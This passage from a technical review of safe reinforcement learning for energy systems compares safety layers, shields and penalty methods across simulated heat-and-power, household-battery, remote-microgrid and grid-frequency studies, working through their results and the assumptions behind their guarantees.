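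Pham and colleagues also compared ways for the agent to learn from corrections. Their simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and with OptLayer it never collided. When the agent learned only from the corrected actions, it failed to learn the task. It needed 4,950 attempts to reach a set level of reward when it learned only from its own proposals, and 3,250 when it learned from both, with the reward for each proposal reduced by the size of the violation.

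The size of the violation matters because many proposals lead to the same corrected action. A proposal of 600, 600 and 800 kW is also corrected to 432, 432 and 632 kW, so without a penalty the agent earns the same reward for a surplus of 700 kW as for one of 400 kW. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing and shows that it removes information the agent needs to improve. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and corrected actions, which is about 118 kW for the original proposal and 292 kW for the larger one.

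*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies SafeFallback and GiveSafe as action replacement and OptLayer as action projection. It adds a third class, action masking, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions. At the heat and power site, masking would require computing the whole set of allowed combinations at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found no efficient general way to do this for continuous actions.

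### Before and after training

| Agent | Deviation before training | Deviation after training | Relative reward before | Relative reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 146.0% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 100.0% |
| SafeFallback | 7.0% | 10.1% | 94.6% | 102.9% |
| GiveSafe | 15.0% | 10.0% | 82.8% | 98.2% |
| OptLayer | 15.6% | 10.4% | 77.8% | 104.0% |

The deviation is the sum of all surpluses and shortfalls in heat production relative to demand over the evaluation week, divided by the week's total demand. Ceusters and colleagues clarified this definition in their 2023 follow-up, which repeats several of the figures. Relative reward compares each agent with the trained unprotected agent, and higher is better. "Before training" means that the agent's proposals are random.

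Without protection, the random agent produced far too much heat, because the site's heating capacity is much larger than its demand. If demand averaged 1,300 kW, a deviation of 146 percent would be a gap of about 1,900 kW in a typical quarter-hour. The trained agent produced too little heat. Its average deviation of 21 percent was above the limit, so at least some individual steps must have been too. Its reward function penalized missing heat too weakly to prevent this. Ceusters and colleagues note that an operator could force the boiler on to cover the shortfall, but that this would itself be a fallback policy.

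The protected agents started much closer to demand. SafeFallback had the best start because the check rejected most random proposals and the priority rule ran the plant. Its deviation then rose from 7.0 to 10.1 percent during training. As the agent learned to make acceptable proposals, its own actions replaced the rule's, and it used the tolerance to produce less heat than the site needed. It therefore earned a higher reward after training, even though it met demand less closely. The GiveSafe and OptLayer agents also ended with a shortfall within the tolerance.

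OptLayer began just above the limit. Ceusters and colleagues explain that its solver cannot work with random forests, so they gave it simpler, less accurate linear formulas. OptLayer's way of correcting actions probably contributed too, because it moves a rejected proposal only to the edge of the allowed band. Almost every random proposal needed correcting, so most steps would have had a predicted deviation of exactly 15 percent, and any error in the wrong direction would have broken the limit. The 2023 follow-up supports this explanation. Its layer had to match demand exactly instead of staying within a band, and OptLayer began at 8.0 percent and ended at 6.1 percent. Krasowski and colleagues warn that small numerical errors can make an action at the edge unsafe, and suggest moving it some distance inside.

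The differences in final reward are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The agents also had different learning settings, including the discount factor γ, which was 0.9 for the unprotected agent, 0.95 for GiveSafe, and 0.7 for SafeFallback and OptLayer. With γ = 0.7, a reward two and a half hours ahead counts for less than 3 percent of an immediate one, compared with 35 percent when γ = 0.9. The reward also combines energy costs with missing or surplus heat, so SafeFallback's 2.9-point advantage does not show that its energy bill was lower.

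The ranking was different in tests where Krasowski and colleagues balanced a simulated pendulum and a small drone. Action replacement earned a higher average reward than projection, and adding a penalty for rejected proposals improved both methods.

How strictly a controller enforces a limit can affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared model predictive control and two RL algorithms on a simulated house with a heat pump. With the largest penalty weight in their main comparison, energy use differed by at most 2 percent between the three. Switching from soft to hard temperature limits changed energy use by 7 to 33 percent. A difference of a few points of reward between the agents at the heat and power site could therefore easily come from how each layer applies the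 heat limit.

### During training

The unprotected agent needed about a year of simulated operation to match the reward that OptLayer achieved before any training. It took one year and five months to match GiveSafe's initial reward, and two years and five months to match SafeFallback's. On a real site, an operator who trained the agent without protection would have had more than two years of worse results than with SafeFallback's random proposals backed by a simple rule.

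OptLayer learned fastest among the protected agents. It overtook GiveSafe after about six months and SafeFallback after ten. The deviations of all three settled at around 10 percent after roughly three years.

Ceusters and colleagues plotted the deviation throughout training, averaged over the five runs. The curves for SafeFallback and GiveSafe never rose above the 15 percent limit, OptLayer's rose slightly above it at the start, and the unprotected agent's never fell to it. The curves begin and end at the figures in the table, so they appear to show evaluation weeks run at intervals. If so, they leave out the exploratory actions in between, and the unprotected agent may have deviated further while exploring than its curve shows.

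Choosing again can also take time. On a laptop, GiveSafe with random proposals needed 2.3 seconds per step on average and 52 seconds at worst. OptLayer averaged 0.23 seconds and SafeFallback 0.04. After training, all three averaged less than 0.1 seconds, because few proposals failed the check. These delays don't matter when the agent acts every 15 minutes, but a 52-second search would be too slow for a controller that has to respond within seconds.

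### How hard the guarantee is

In the journal version, Ceusters and colleagues claim "hard-constraint satisfaction guarantees both during training and deployment". The claim holds for the heat output that the layer predicts, whatever the agent proposes, as long as the replacement action is safe. Whether it holds for the plant itself also depends on how accurate the predictions are.

The limit is generous. At a demand of 1,300 kW, any production between 1,105 and 1,495 kW satisfies it. The layer checks each step separately, so a shortfall in one step is not added to the next. The site could therefore produce 130 kW, or 10 percent, too little all winter without a violation, even though the missing heat would add up to 3.1 MWh a day, nearly the full capacity of the heat store.

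The predictions can also be wrong. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee requires a check that may reject some safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one, so its model must cover every possible error. A random forest fitted to past data can predict too high or too low, and the published error figures are averages, so individual errors can be larger. The average errors for the four heat devices add up to about 30 kW. If the layer predicts a surplus of 190 kW, it allows the action, but an actual surplus 30 kW higher would exceed the plant's limit of 195 kW.

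The simulation also has no PID controllers to hold each device at its set-point. The resulting control error of about 5 percent adds another 65 kW in the example, though a real plant with such controllers should avoid most of it. When Ceusters and colleagues ran the priority rule on its own in 2023, the combined effect was a 6.3 percent deviation from demand, which the rule aims to match exactly.

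Ceusters and colleagues suggest setting the check's tolerance below what the plant can accept. To allow for both errors in the simulated example, the layer would have to reject any predicted gap above about 100 kW. A guarantee would require an even smaller tolerance, based on the largest possible errors instead of the average errors.

Ceusters and colleagues observed in 2023 that an agent can also learn to exploit these errors in the constraint functions. Producing heat costs money, so a trained agent pushes the plant towards the lowest output the layer allows. The team updated the functions for the heat pump and the store with new data during training. The mean error fell from 3.64 to 1.14 percent of the device's range for the heat pump, and from 4.18 to 2.21 percent for the store. But the trained agent still deviated by 6.5 percent, slightly more than the 6.2 percent of a similar agent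 with fixed functions.

The priority rule can also fail to match demand, because the boiler cannot run below 200 kW. At a demand of 1,190 kW, the rule assigns 1,000 kW to the CHP unit and 190 kW to the boiler. If the boiler stays off, the site is 16 percent short. If the software instead raises every such command to 200 kW, a demand of 1,010 kW leads to a surplus of almost 19 percent. The heat store could make up the difference, but the rule does not use it, and SafeFallback carries out the rule's action without checking it.

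Projection has a different weakness in that its solver may find no allowed action. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a 2026 review of building control, notes that projection layers cannot guarantee an allowed action unless they have a fallback. Ceusters and colleagues added a fallback to OptLayer in 2023, and Ruddick and colleagues later tested the combination, OptLayerPolicy, on real home batteries.

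The results in the table are averages, so we cannot tell from them whether every step was safe. Suppose demand is constant and a policy misses it by 5 percent in 560 of the week's 672 quarter-hours and by 35 percent in the other 112. Its average deviation is 10 percent, about the same as for the trained protected agents, even though it broke the limit for 28 hours. Hours of low demand also have little effect on the total. A quarter-hour with a quarter of the average demand and a deviation of 60 percent adds only as much as one with average demand and a deviation of 15 percent.

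GiveSafe's starting average of 15.0 percent suggests that some quarter-hour steps exceeded the 15 percent limit. If none did, nearly every step would have to be right at the limit to produce that average. But random proposals that pass the check should be spread across the allowed band and average roughly half the limit. Either the plant deviated well beyond what the layer predicted, or the layer allowed more than 15 percent of current demand at some steps.

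The number of steps above the limit and the largest deviation would have been much better evidence. The data existed, since the simulator produced about 2.6 million training steps for each agent. The 2026 review, for example, reports that the largest voltage violation with one projection layer in a power network was about 1 percent of the nominal voltage.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for a stricter guarantee by looking beyond the current step. It simulates a household with a battery and a heat pump, where the battery's charge and the room temperature must stay within their limits at all times. The method computes in advance a set of states from which the controller can bring the system back within its limits in one step. At the heat and power site, a similar calculation could cover the charge of the battery and the heat store, which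 the 2022 constraints left out.

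## Microgrids that must run without the main grid

The safety layers at the heat and power site checked one quarter-hour at a time, and the main grid covered any gap in electricity. A microgrid, a small local power network, can lose its connection to the main grid, and some microgrids never had one. Without that connection, an action can respect every limit when the agent takes it and still make a power cut unavoidable a few minutes later. The safety layer therefore has to check whether a safe action will remain available afterwards. Researchers have tried this in simulation on a house that must be ready for an outage and on a village with no grid connection.

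### A house with an hour in reserve

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) simulates a house with solar panels, a grid connection and two identical batteries. Each battery must hold between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh and can charge or discharge at up to 3.5 kW. The grid connection carries up to 5 kW in either direction. Every minute, the agent chooses the power of each battery and the exchange with the grid. The study also sets a limit for islanding, which means running without the main grid. At every moment, the batteries must hold enough energy to run the house for an hour if the grid connection fails.

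Minimising cost conflicts with this limit. The house buys electricity at 0.30 euros per kWh and sells it at 0.06, and the cost function adds 0.15 for wear for every kWh that enters or leaves a battery. Storing a kWh of solar power and using it later therefore costs 0.36 euros, 0.06 in lost sales and 0.30 in wear, to avoid a purchase at 0.30. Using energy that is already in the battery saves 0.15 per kWh, because it avoids the same purchase and adds only 0.15 in wear. An agent that minimised cost alone would therefore empty the batteries and leave them empty.

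### Working back from the end of the hour

How much charge the house needs now depends on what it will consume over the next hour. Eichelbeck and colleagues calculate this with backward reachability, which starts from the states that are acceptable at the end and works out, step by step, which earlier states can lead there. Let L be the set of charge levels within the batteries' limits, and Sₖ the set of charge levels that are safe k minutes into an outage. Then

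S₆₀ = L

Sₖ₋₁ = { x in L : some allowed battery power takes x into Sₖ }, for k = 60, 59, …, 1.

Battery power is allowed if it stays within 3.5 kW per battery and exactly matches the net load, which is consumption minus solar output. The calculation works back 60 steps to S₀, the set that must contain the current charge.

Suppose the net load will be 2 kW for the whole hour. At a discharge efficiency of 98 percent, the batteries have to release 2/0.98 = 2.04 kWh, or 0.034 kWh a minute. At the end of the hour they may be down to their combined floor of 0.68 kWh. Ignoring self-discharge, the lowest safe charge is as follows:

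| Minutes of outage left | Lowest safe combined charge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 kWh |
| 1 | 0.71 kWh |
| 15 | 1.19 kWh |
| 30 | 1.70 kWh |
| 60 | 2.72 kWh |

So the house needs 2.72 kWh while it is still connected. Self-discharge at the study's rate raises this to about 2.74 kWh.

Two batteries with enough combined charge cannot always supply the house, because each can deliver only limited power. At a net load of 5 kW, the house needs 5.78 kWh in total. If one battery holds 5.44 kWh and the other is at its floor of 0.34 kWh, they meet this total, but the first can deliver only 3.5 kW, so the house is 1.5 kW short from the first minute. For this load, each battery must hold at least 1.87 kWh. The safe set is therefore a two-dimensional shape, with one dimension for each battery. Eichelbeck and colleagues describe it with constrained zonotopes, which represent a many-sided shape by its centre,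 a list of directions and some equations. The computing effort grows only polynomially with the number of batteries, whereas with ordinary polytopes the effort for one operation in each backward step grows exponentially.

The safe set also has an upper limit. If the panels produce more than the house consumes during an outage, the batteries must absorb the surplus, because the panels cannot be turned down in the model. Eichelbeck and colleagues plan for the highest net load in the forecast range, which is cautious if the danger is a shortage, but the lowest net load would be the cautious choice for a surplus.

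### Holding the agent to the reserve

Once the layer has the safe set, it replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the next state inside the set. Suppose the net load is again 2 kW, the batteries hold a combined 2.80 kWh, and the agent proposes covering the whole load from the batteries. After two minutes the charge is 2.73 kWh. A third minute would take it to 2.70 kWh, below the required 2.72. A check of the battery limits alone would allow this, because the batteries would still be a fifth full and no device would be near a limit. The layer instead cuts the batteries' combined power to about 0.66 kW for that minute, and the microgrid buys the other 1.34 kW from the main grid.

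This works smoothly as long as the required reserve changes slowly. If a new forecast raised the expected net load for the next hour from 2 to 3 kW, the requirement would jump by 1.02 kWh. While the house still draws 2 kW, the connection has only 3 kW left for charging, so the batteries would need about 21 minutes to reach the new requirement, and no action could satisfy the limit until then. Eichelbeck and colleagues assume that the equipment is large enough for the chosen hour, but in this example the charging speed matters as much as the size of the batteries.

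### Fifty test days

The study compares three controllers. The first was an agent that used the full safety layer in both training and testing. The second was the same trained agent, tested without the layer's islanding part. The third was an agent that never had the islanding part and received a penalty during training proportional to the missing reserve. All three kept the rest of the layer, which enforces the power balance, the battery limits and the capacity of the connection.

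| Over 50 simulated days | Full layer throughout | Islanding part removed after training | Trained with a penalty instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall in reserve | 0.00000006 kWh | 0.40 kWh | 0.67 kWh |
| Mean cost per day | 122.69 | 121.39 | 114.34 |
| Mean penalty per day | 120.96 | 128.16 | 156.10 |

With the full layer, the shortfall was practically zero, and Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute the remainder to the solver's numerical tolerance. At a net load of 2 kW, a shortfall of 0.40 kWh means the house would lose power about 12 minutes before the end of the hour, and 0.67 kWh means about 20 minutes. This would happen only if the grid failed while the reserve was too small, so an operator could run either of the weaker controllers for years without discovering the problem.

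During training, too, the agent with the full layer always met the reserve requirement. The penalty-trained agent kept violating it even after its reward had levelled off, so the stable reward did not show that this agent had learned the limit.

The full layer cost about 7 percent more per day than the penalty-trained agent, but removing its islanding part after training lowered the cost by only 1 percent. Most of the difference therefore comes from the policies the agents learned, and little from the islanding part's corrections during execution. The penalty-trained agent also saved some money by using energy it was supposed to keep in reserve. The study reports one figure per controller and does not show how results vary across training runs, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the gap between practically zero and 0.40 kWh.

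The test measured whether the batteries held the reserve that the layer had calculated from the forecasts. Eichelbeck and colleagues made these forecasts by smoothing the real measurements and adding artificial noise, so the test provides little evidence of how the layer would perform when a forecast misses a real peak in consumption. *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024), a later paper, presents a software tool that derives such layers automatically. According to the paper, a guarantee of this kind requires a model that covers everything the real system can do, forecast errors that stay within their stated bounds, and a controller that can always steer the system into a set of states where it can remain safe indefinitely.

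### Removing the layer after training

The results from the house give little support for using a safety layer to prevent violations during training and then running the finished policy without it. The agent trained behind the full layer had a smaller worst shortfall than the one trained with penalties, 0.40 kWh against 0.67 kWh, but it had not learned to keep the limit by itself.

One likely reason is that the agent lacks the forecast that the layer uses to set the limit. The layer calculates the reserve from the forecast for the next 60 minutes, while the agent receives the present load and solar output, and forecasts for two, four, six and eight hours ahead. The agent therefore could not have reproduced the layer's decisions exactly, however long it trained.

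Action aliasing, described earlier for the heat and power site, may be another reason. The agent received a penalty for the size of each correction. Yet even with the full layer, its daily penalty was about as large as its daily cost, so the trained agent still relied on corrections.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested removal directly on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight. The limits on its position were slightly tighter than the figure-eight itself, so following the path exactly meant breaking them. The team trained agents behind a safety filter with different penalties for corrections, then tested each agent with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250:

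| Penalty weight in training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Agents trained with a small penalty for corrections depended on the filter so heavily that they could hardly fly without it. Those trained with a large penalty kept their score when the filter was removed. Every agent broke the limits without the filter, although those with larger penalties did so less often. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even when training includes this penalty.

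The filter also helped during training, when only about 0.2 percent of steps broke a limit, compared with 67 to 83 percent without it. The remaining violations occurred because the team had softened the limits so that the filter's optimisation would always have a solution.

Theory also supports keeping the layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the system to a state from which safety is no longer certain. The paper proves that if an agent learns the best policy with such a filter and then runs with the same filter, it earns as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit. The proof covers the policy and the filter together. Without the filter, the policy may take unsafe actions, because proposing them during training did not reduce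 its reward.

In experiments with a simulated car, a filter that checked whether the car could still stop allowed no violations in training, while one based on a learned estimate of safety allowed some. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which applies the same idea to robots in a competitive game, also treats using the same filter in both training and execution as critical.

Even when the theorem applies, the best policy that keeps an hour's reserve will usually cost more than the best policy without one. The theorem also assumes a filter that intervenes only when needed. The layer in the house holds back enough energy for the worst forecast, which is sometimes more than the house turns out to need.

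### A village with no connection

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) simulates a village that must always generate its own electricity. Three of the five authors work at the research institute of Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electric utility. Remote communities usually burn diesel for power, and an earlier workshop paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Remote Microgrid Optimization with Industrial Constraints* (Nekoei, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2024), estimated that better control could save millions of litres of it a year.

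The village has a wind turbine, a 672 kWh battery and two fuel generators of 400 kW each. Demand varies between 180 and 540 kW, with an average of 320 kW. The available wind power varies between 0 and 400 kW and averages 272 kW. Both series come from a year of measurements at remote microgrids. The agent acts once a minute and tries to use little fuel without wearing out the battery. The system has to respect these limits:

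| Applies to | Limits |
|---|---|
| Battery | Charge between 10 and 90 percent, or down to 5 percent in an emergency; power up to 600 kW |
| Each generator, when starting or stopping | 3 minutes of warm-up at 100 kW; 5 minutes of cool-down at 0 kW; at least 30 minutes of running time |
| Each generator, when running | 120 to 400 kW, or up to 440 kW in an emergency; at most 70 percent of rated power on average over the last 48 hours of operation |
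| Both generators together | The second runs only if the first does; both run at the same percentage of their rated power |
| Whole microgrid | Generation equals demand in every minute |

The last limit is the critical one, because a shortage causes a power cut. The limits on starting and stopping make it depend on the future. A generator that has just received a stop command needs five minutes to cool down and three to warm up again, so it cannot deliver its normal output for eight minutes.

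Suppose demand is 320 kW, the wind supplies 350 kW and the battery is 10.5 percent full. The agent stops the only running generator, which saves fuel and breaks no limit, since the wind covers demand with 30 kW to spare. Then the wind drops to zero. The battery has to supply 320 kW for five minutes and 220 kW for the three minutes of warm-up, or 37.7 kWh in all. With a 5 percent loss on discharge, that takes 39.7 kWh out of the battery, which holds only 37.0 kWh above its emergency floor of 5 percent. The battery reaches that floor after about seven minutes and 20 seconds, and the village loses power about 40 seconds before the generator is ready.

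### Shielded controller units

The limits in the table affect one another. For example, the power balance depends on how much the generators can deliver, which depends on their average output over the last two days. Nekoei and colleagues argue that a single safety layer for all such limits is hard to design and easy to get wrong, and they cite the layer for the house as an example. They propose instead dividing the work among shielded controller units, each enforcing the limits of one device or group of devices.

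Every unit has a dispatcher and a digital twin. The dispatcher checks each command it receives, corrects it if necessary and passes it on. The digital twin is a simulation of the unit's equipment that the system keeps up to date with sensor readings. The dispatcher uses it to predict the effects of a command.

The designer sorts the limits by the devices they concern. Limits on the same devices go into the same unit, and two units may share a device only if one unit contains the other. In the village, this produces three levels:

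- At the bottom, each generator has its own unit.
- In the middle, one unit coordinates the two generators, and the battery and the wind turbine each have a unit of their own.
- At the top, one unit is responsible for the power balance of the whole microgrid.

The agent communicates only with the top unit, sending it one command to start a generator, stop one or leave them as they are, and another that sets how much power the battery should take or deliver. The top unit then uses wind before fuel, runs the generators to cover the remaining demand, and adjusts the battery if supply and demand still do not match.

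Suppose demand is 400 kW, the wind supplies 150 kW and one generator is running. The agent issues a command to charge the battery at 100 kW. The generator would have to produce 350 kW, which is below its normal maximum, but its two-day average has reached the ceiling, so it can now run at no more than 280 kW. The twin of the generator's unit includes this restriction, and the top unit uses that twin to simulate the command. Wind and generator together can supply only 430 kW, so the top unit reduces the charging power to 30 kW.

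The division makes the system easier to approve because an engineer can examine the rules for one generator without studying the whole microgrid. It is less useful when limits connect many devices. For example, a limit linking the battery to only one generator would have to go into the top unit. Each higher unit also contains copies of the twins below it, so the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of levels. With three levels, a complete step took less than 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor.

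### Looking nine minutes ahead

To prevent a situation like the one with the stopped generator, the top unit has a recovery shield. Before it carries out a start or stop command, it simulates the next nine minutes, assuming that it will order a generator to start in every minute after the first. It does this for two cases:

- In the worst case, demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its minimum, each at the fastest rate on record, while the agent discharges the battery at full power. The simulated devices may use their emergency reserves.
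- In the steady case, demand and wind stay as they are, but the devices may not use their reserves.

If either simulation ends in a shortage, the unit replaces the command with the most similar one that prevents the shortage. It changes a command to stop into a command to do nothing or, if that would still lead to a shortage, a command to start.

Backward reachability would find every state from which some sequence of actions avoids a shortage. The recovery shield tests only one sequence, so it may reject a command that another sequence could have made safe. But it needs no set calculations and can handle devices that switch on and off.

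Nine minutes are enough because the village has two generators. Even if both have reached their two-day ceiling, they can supply 560 kW together, more than the highest demand in the data. Once both are running, the village has power for as long as the fuel lasts. The house has no generator, so its batteries have to supply it for the entire outage.

The shield also uses historical extremes instead of forecasts, so a bad forecast cannot undermine it. But if demand rises faster than it ever has before, the rise will exceed the worst case used by the shield.

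### Fuel savings

Nekoei and colleagues trained agents for 100,000 simulated minutes, or about 69 days, and tested them on the first ten days of each month from February to November. With the controller units in place, the agents used an average of 24 percent less fuel over ten training runs than a rule currently used in industry, with similar battery wear. The team checked that the agents broke none of the limits in these tests. Training episodes started at random times of the year, apparently in the same year of data, so the agents may have trained on some of the test days.

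The industrial rule always keeps one generator running. A running generator produces at least 120 kW and burns 0.25 litres per kWh plus 10 litres an hour. It therefore burns at least 40 litres an hour, or 960 litres a day, even when the wind could supply the whole village. Much of the saving probably comes from switching this generator off when it is safe, which is the decision the recovery shield checks.

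The controller units keep the agent within the limits, but they do not optimize fuel or battery use. An agent that chose its commands at random stayed within the limits but performed poorly.

The 24 percent saving is relative to the industrial rule. The conclusion of the 2026 paper also presents it as a saving over standard constrained learning methods, but the same figure appears in the 2025 version, which did not include a constrained learning method.

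### Shielding and Lagrangian penalties

The constrained method that the team added in 2026 uses Lagrangian penalties, the adjustable penalty weights described earlier for constrained Markov decision processes. The agent's reward becomes

r − Σ λᵢ wᵢ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the cost of violating limit i, wᵢ a fixed weight and λᵢ an adjustable multiplier. The two costs in this study are power imbalance and generator overload. After every simulated day, the method updates each multiplier:

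λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + ηᵢ (c̄ᵢ − dᵢ) )

Here c̄ᵢ is the average cost over the day, dᵢ the permitted cost and ηᵢ the size of the adjustment.

The Lagrangian agent avoided shortages in the test, while an agent with an ordinary penalty for shortages and no recovery shield sometimes had them. Both used more fuel than the shielded agents, though the paper shows this for the Lagrangian agent only in a chart. Nekoei and colleagues explain that agents under penalties become too cautious. For instance, agents with an ordinary penalty kept their generators on for longer, which makes a penalty less likely.

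The test therefore does not show that Lagrangian penalties fail in execution, but it does not rule out rare failures. By the same calculation as for the earlier test year, 100 independent days without a shortage are compatible with about eleven days of shortage a year. In training, the multipliers again respond only to violations that have already happened, so if the agent had trained on a real microgrid, the villagers would have experienced the power cuts it learned from.

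On a larger network, the same kind of method did not eliminate all limit violations, even in testing. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to run 54 generators on a simulated transmission network. Lagrangian penalties eliminated shortfalls in reserve capacity and reduced the rate of line overloads from 36 to 6 percent, while the daily operating cost rose from 1.58 to 3.50 million pounds. When the team lowered the line ratings by 15 percent without retraining, the overload rate rose to 16 percent. A safety layer with a correct network model could take the new ratings as an input, although it might often have to correct an agent trained under the old ones.

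Penalties can also do harm when a shield is already in place. Nekoei and colleagues trained some agents behind the recovery shield with a penalty for every intervention, and these did worse than agents trained without the penalty. The drone agents, by contrast, scored best with a moderate penalty. One difference is that the drone's penalty grew with the size of the correction, so the agent could learn how far off it was. The recovery shield intervenes because of a simulated worst case that the agent cannot easily foresee, so a penalized agent learns to keep a wide margin and burns more fuel. For a shield that stays in place, as in the village, it seems better to leave out the penalty.

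### What the village's guarantee assumes

Nekoei and colleagues state that the units guarantee compliance at every level if the digital twins are accurate and each unit's own shield is correct. A correct shield needs the right rules and the right numbers. If an engineer entered four minutes for the cool-down instead of five, the recovery shield would allow some stop commands that lead to a shortage. The guarantee also covers only the limits and events in the model, which leaves out events such as a generator failing to start.

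The twins were accurate in the test because the simulation gave them the exact state of each device after every minute. The team considers this realistic because precise sensors exist for batteries, generators and wind turbines. But a battery's charge is usually estimated from measurements of current and voltage, and the tests on real home batteries discussed later show how model errors can lead to violations. In the village, an error of one percentage point in the charge is 6.7 kWh, enough to supply the average demand for 72 seconds. In the example with the stopped generator, the battery ran out about 40 seconds too early, so an error of this size could determine whether the power stays on.

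Nekoei and colleagues suggest using cautious margins where a twin is imperfect. If the charge could be wrong by one percentage point, the recovery shield could subtract that point before each simulation. The shield would then sometimes keep a generator running when stopping it would have been safe, which would forgo part of the fuel saving.

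## Frequency, voltage and battery scheduling: policies trained in simulation and then run

An agent that trains entirely in simulation needs to keep to the limits only once its policy runs on the real system. Penalties during training may not ensure that it does, and a safety layer added afterwards may interfere with what the policy has learned. Three simulation studies report training and execution separately. They cover the frequency of a small grid, the hourly schedule of a site with generators and a battery, and the voltage in a residential network.

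### Safe in training, unsafe in testing

A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Conventional generators correct a deviation by changing their output roughly in proportion to it. Batteries, wind turbines and solar panels connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters. These can follow almost any rule, so an RL agent can look for a better one than the proportional response.

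In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) simulated a network with three generators, three loads and three inverters. The agent adjusted the inverters' power every 0.05 seconds. The state contained each generator's frequency deviation and its rotor angle, which measures how far the rotor is ahead of or behind a reference that turns at the nominal frequency. Operators limit these angles because generators can fall out of step if the angles drift too far apart. The limit in the study was 0.1 radians, just under 6 degrees.

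Tabas and Zhang trained one policy with a penalty proportional to the size of each violation, and another that could choose only safe actions. Training lasted 200 episodes of 100 steps, or less than 17 minutes of simulated operation. The penalty-trained policy broke the limit in early episodes but eventually stayed within it. When both policies were tested from the same starting state with the same sequence of load changes, the penalty-trained policy broke the limit again, while the policy restricted to safe actions did not.

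The paper shows only one such test run, which is enough to prove that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, but not enough to estimate a failure rate. Tabas and Zhang explain that an agent encounters only a limited number of disturbances in training, and that a neural network's response to others is hard to predict. The training record was also short. Even if the last 100 episodes had all been free of violations, the calculation used earlier for a test year would still allow violations in about 3 percent of episodes, or roughly one every three minutes with five-second episodes.

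### Staying inside an invariant set

The constrained policy relies on a robust controlled-invariant set, which is a set of states that are all within the limits. From any state in the set, some controller can keep the system in the set forever, despite any disturbances within stated bounds.

Not every state within the limits belongs to such a set. Suppose a rotor angle is 0.095 radians and growing by 0.2 radians per second. It will reach 0.105 radians in 0.05 seconds. In the model, the inverters change the frequency first and the angle only one step later, so no action can prevent this violation.

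Let S be the invariant set. For a state x in S, the safe actions are

Ω(x) = { u in U : Ax + Bu + Ed lies in S for every d in D },

where u is the inverters' power, U its allowed range, d the disturbance and D the set of disturbances considered possible. The matrices A, B and E describe how state, action and disturbance determine the next state. Any action from Ω(x) leads to another state in S, where a safe action again exists. A check of one step therefore protects the system indefinitely, whereas the safe set for the house with two batteries covered an outage of one hour.

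Tabas and Zhang compute S once, before training, together with a linear controller Kx that keeps the system inside it. S is the largest set they can find with such a controller. A nonlinear controller might keep a larger set safe, so the method may rule out some states unnecessarily.

### Turning any output into a safe action

The policy still has to choose an action from Ω(x), whose shape changes with the state. Tabas and Zhang do this with a formula they call a gauge map, whereas a projection layer would solve an optimisation problem at every step.

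The neural network produces a list of numbers v, each between −1 and 1. These outputs form a box around zero, and the formula stretches or shrinks the box into the shape of the safe set. It first moves the safe set so that the linear controller's action Kx lies at zero. The sides of the moved set are inequalities of the form Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ. The final action is then

u = Kx + ( ‖v‖ / γ(v) ) v, with γ(v) = max over i of Fᵢ·v / gᵢ,

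where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value in v.

In an example with two inverters, each may, after the move, add or subtract up to 2 MW, but together they may add at most 1 MW. The network's output is v = (0.8, 0.4), so ‖v‖ = 0.8. The ratios of output to limit are 0.8/2, 0.4/2 and 1.2/1, and γ(v) is the largest, 1.2. The formula multiplies the output by 0.8/1.2, which adds about 0.53 MW to the linear controller's command for the first inverter and 0.27 MW to its command for the second. Together they add 0.8 MW, which is 80 percent of the joint limit, just as the output was 80 percent of the way to the edge of the box.

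Different outputs always lead to different actions, so the action aliasing described for projection layers does not occur. The formula is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network would change the final action. The policy is safe even before training, when the network's outputs are arbitrary. After training, it achieved lower costs than the linear controller in several test runs.

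The guarantee depends on the matrices and on D. Tabas and Zhang note that a designer can enlarge D to cover modelling errors, but they leave changes in the network's layout to future work. Their simulation appears to use the same linear equations as the safety calculation, so it did not test whether D would be large enough for a real grid.

### Scheduling with MIP-DQN

In *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Hou, Vergara and colleagues (2023) impose hard limits only when the policy runs. Their simulated site has solar panels, a battery that charges or discharges at up to 100 kW, and three generators with maximum outputs of 150, 375 and 500 kW. Every hour, the agent sets the battery and the generators. The main grid makes up the difference between supply and demand up to 30 kW, and any difference beyond that is an imbalance.

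The algorithm, MIP-DQN, trains an actor and a critic, as TD3 did at the heat and power site. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the value of action a in state s. During training, only a penalty in the reward discourages imbalances. After training, Hou and colleagues discard the actor. In each hour of operation, the algorithm searches for the action with the highest Q among those that satisfy the limits.

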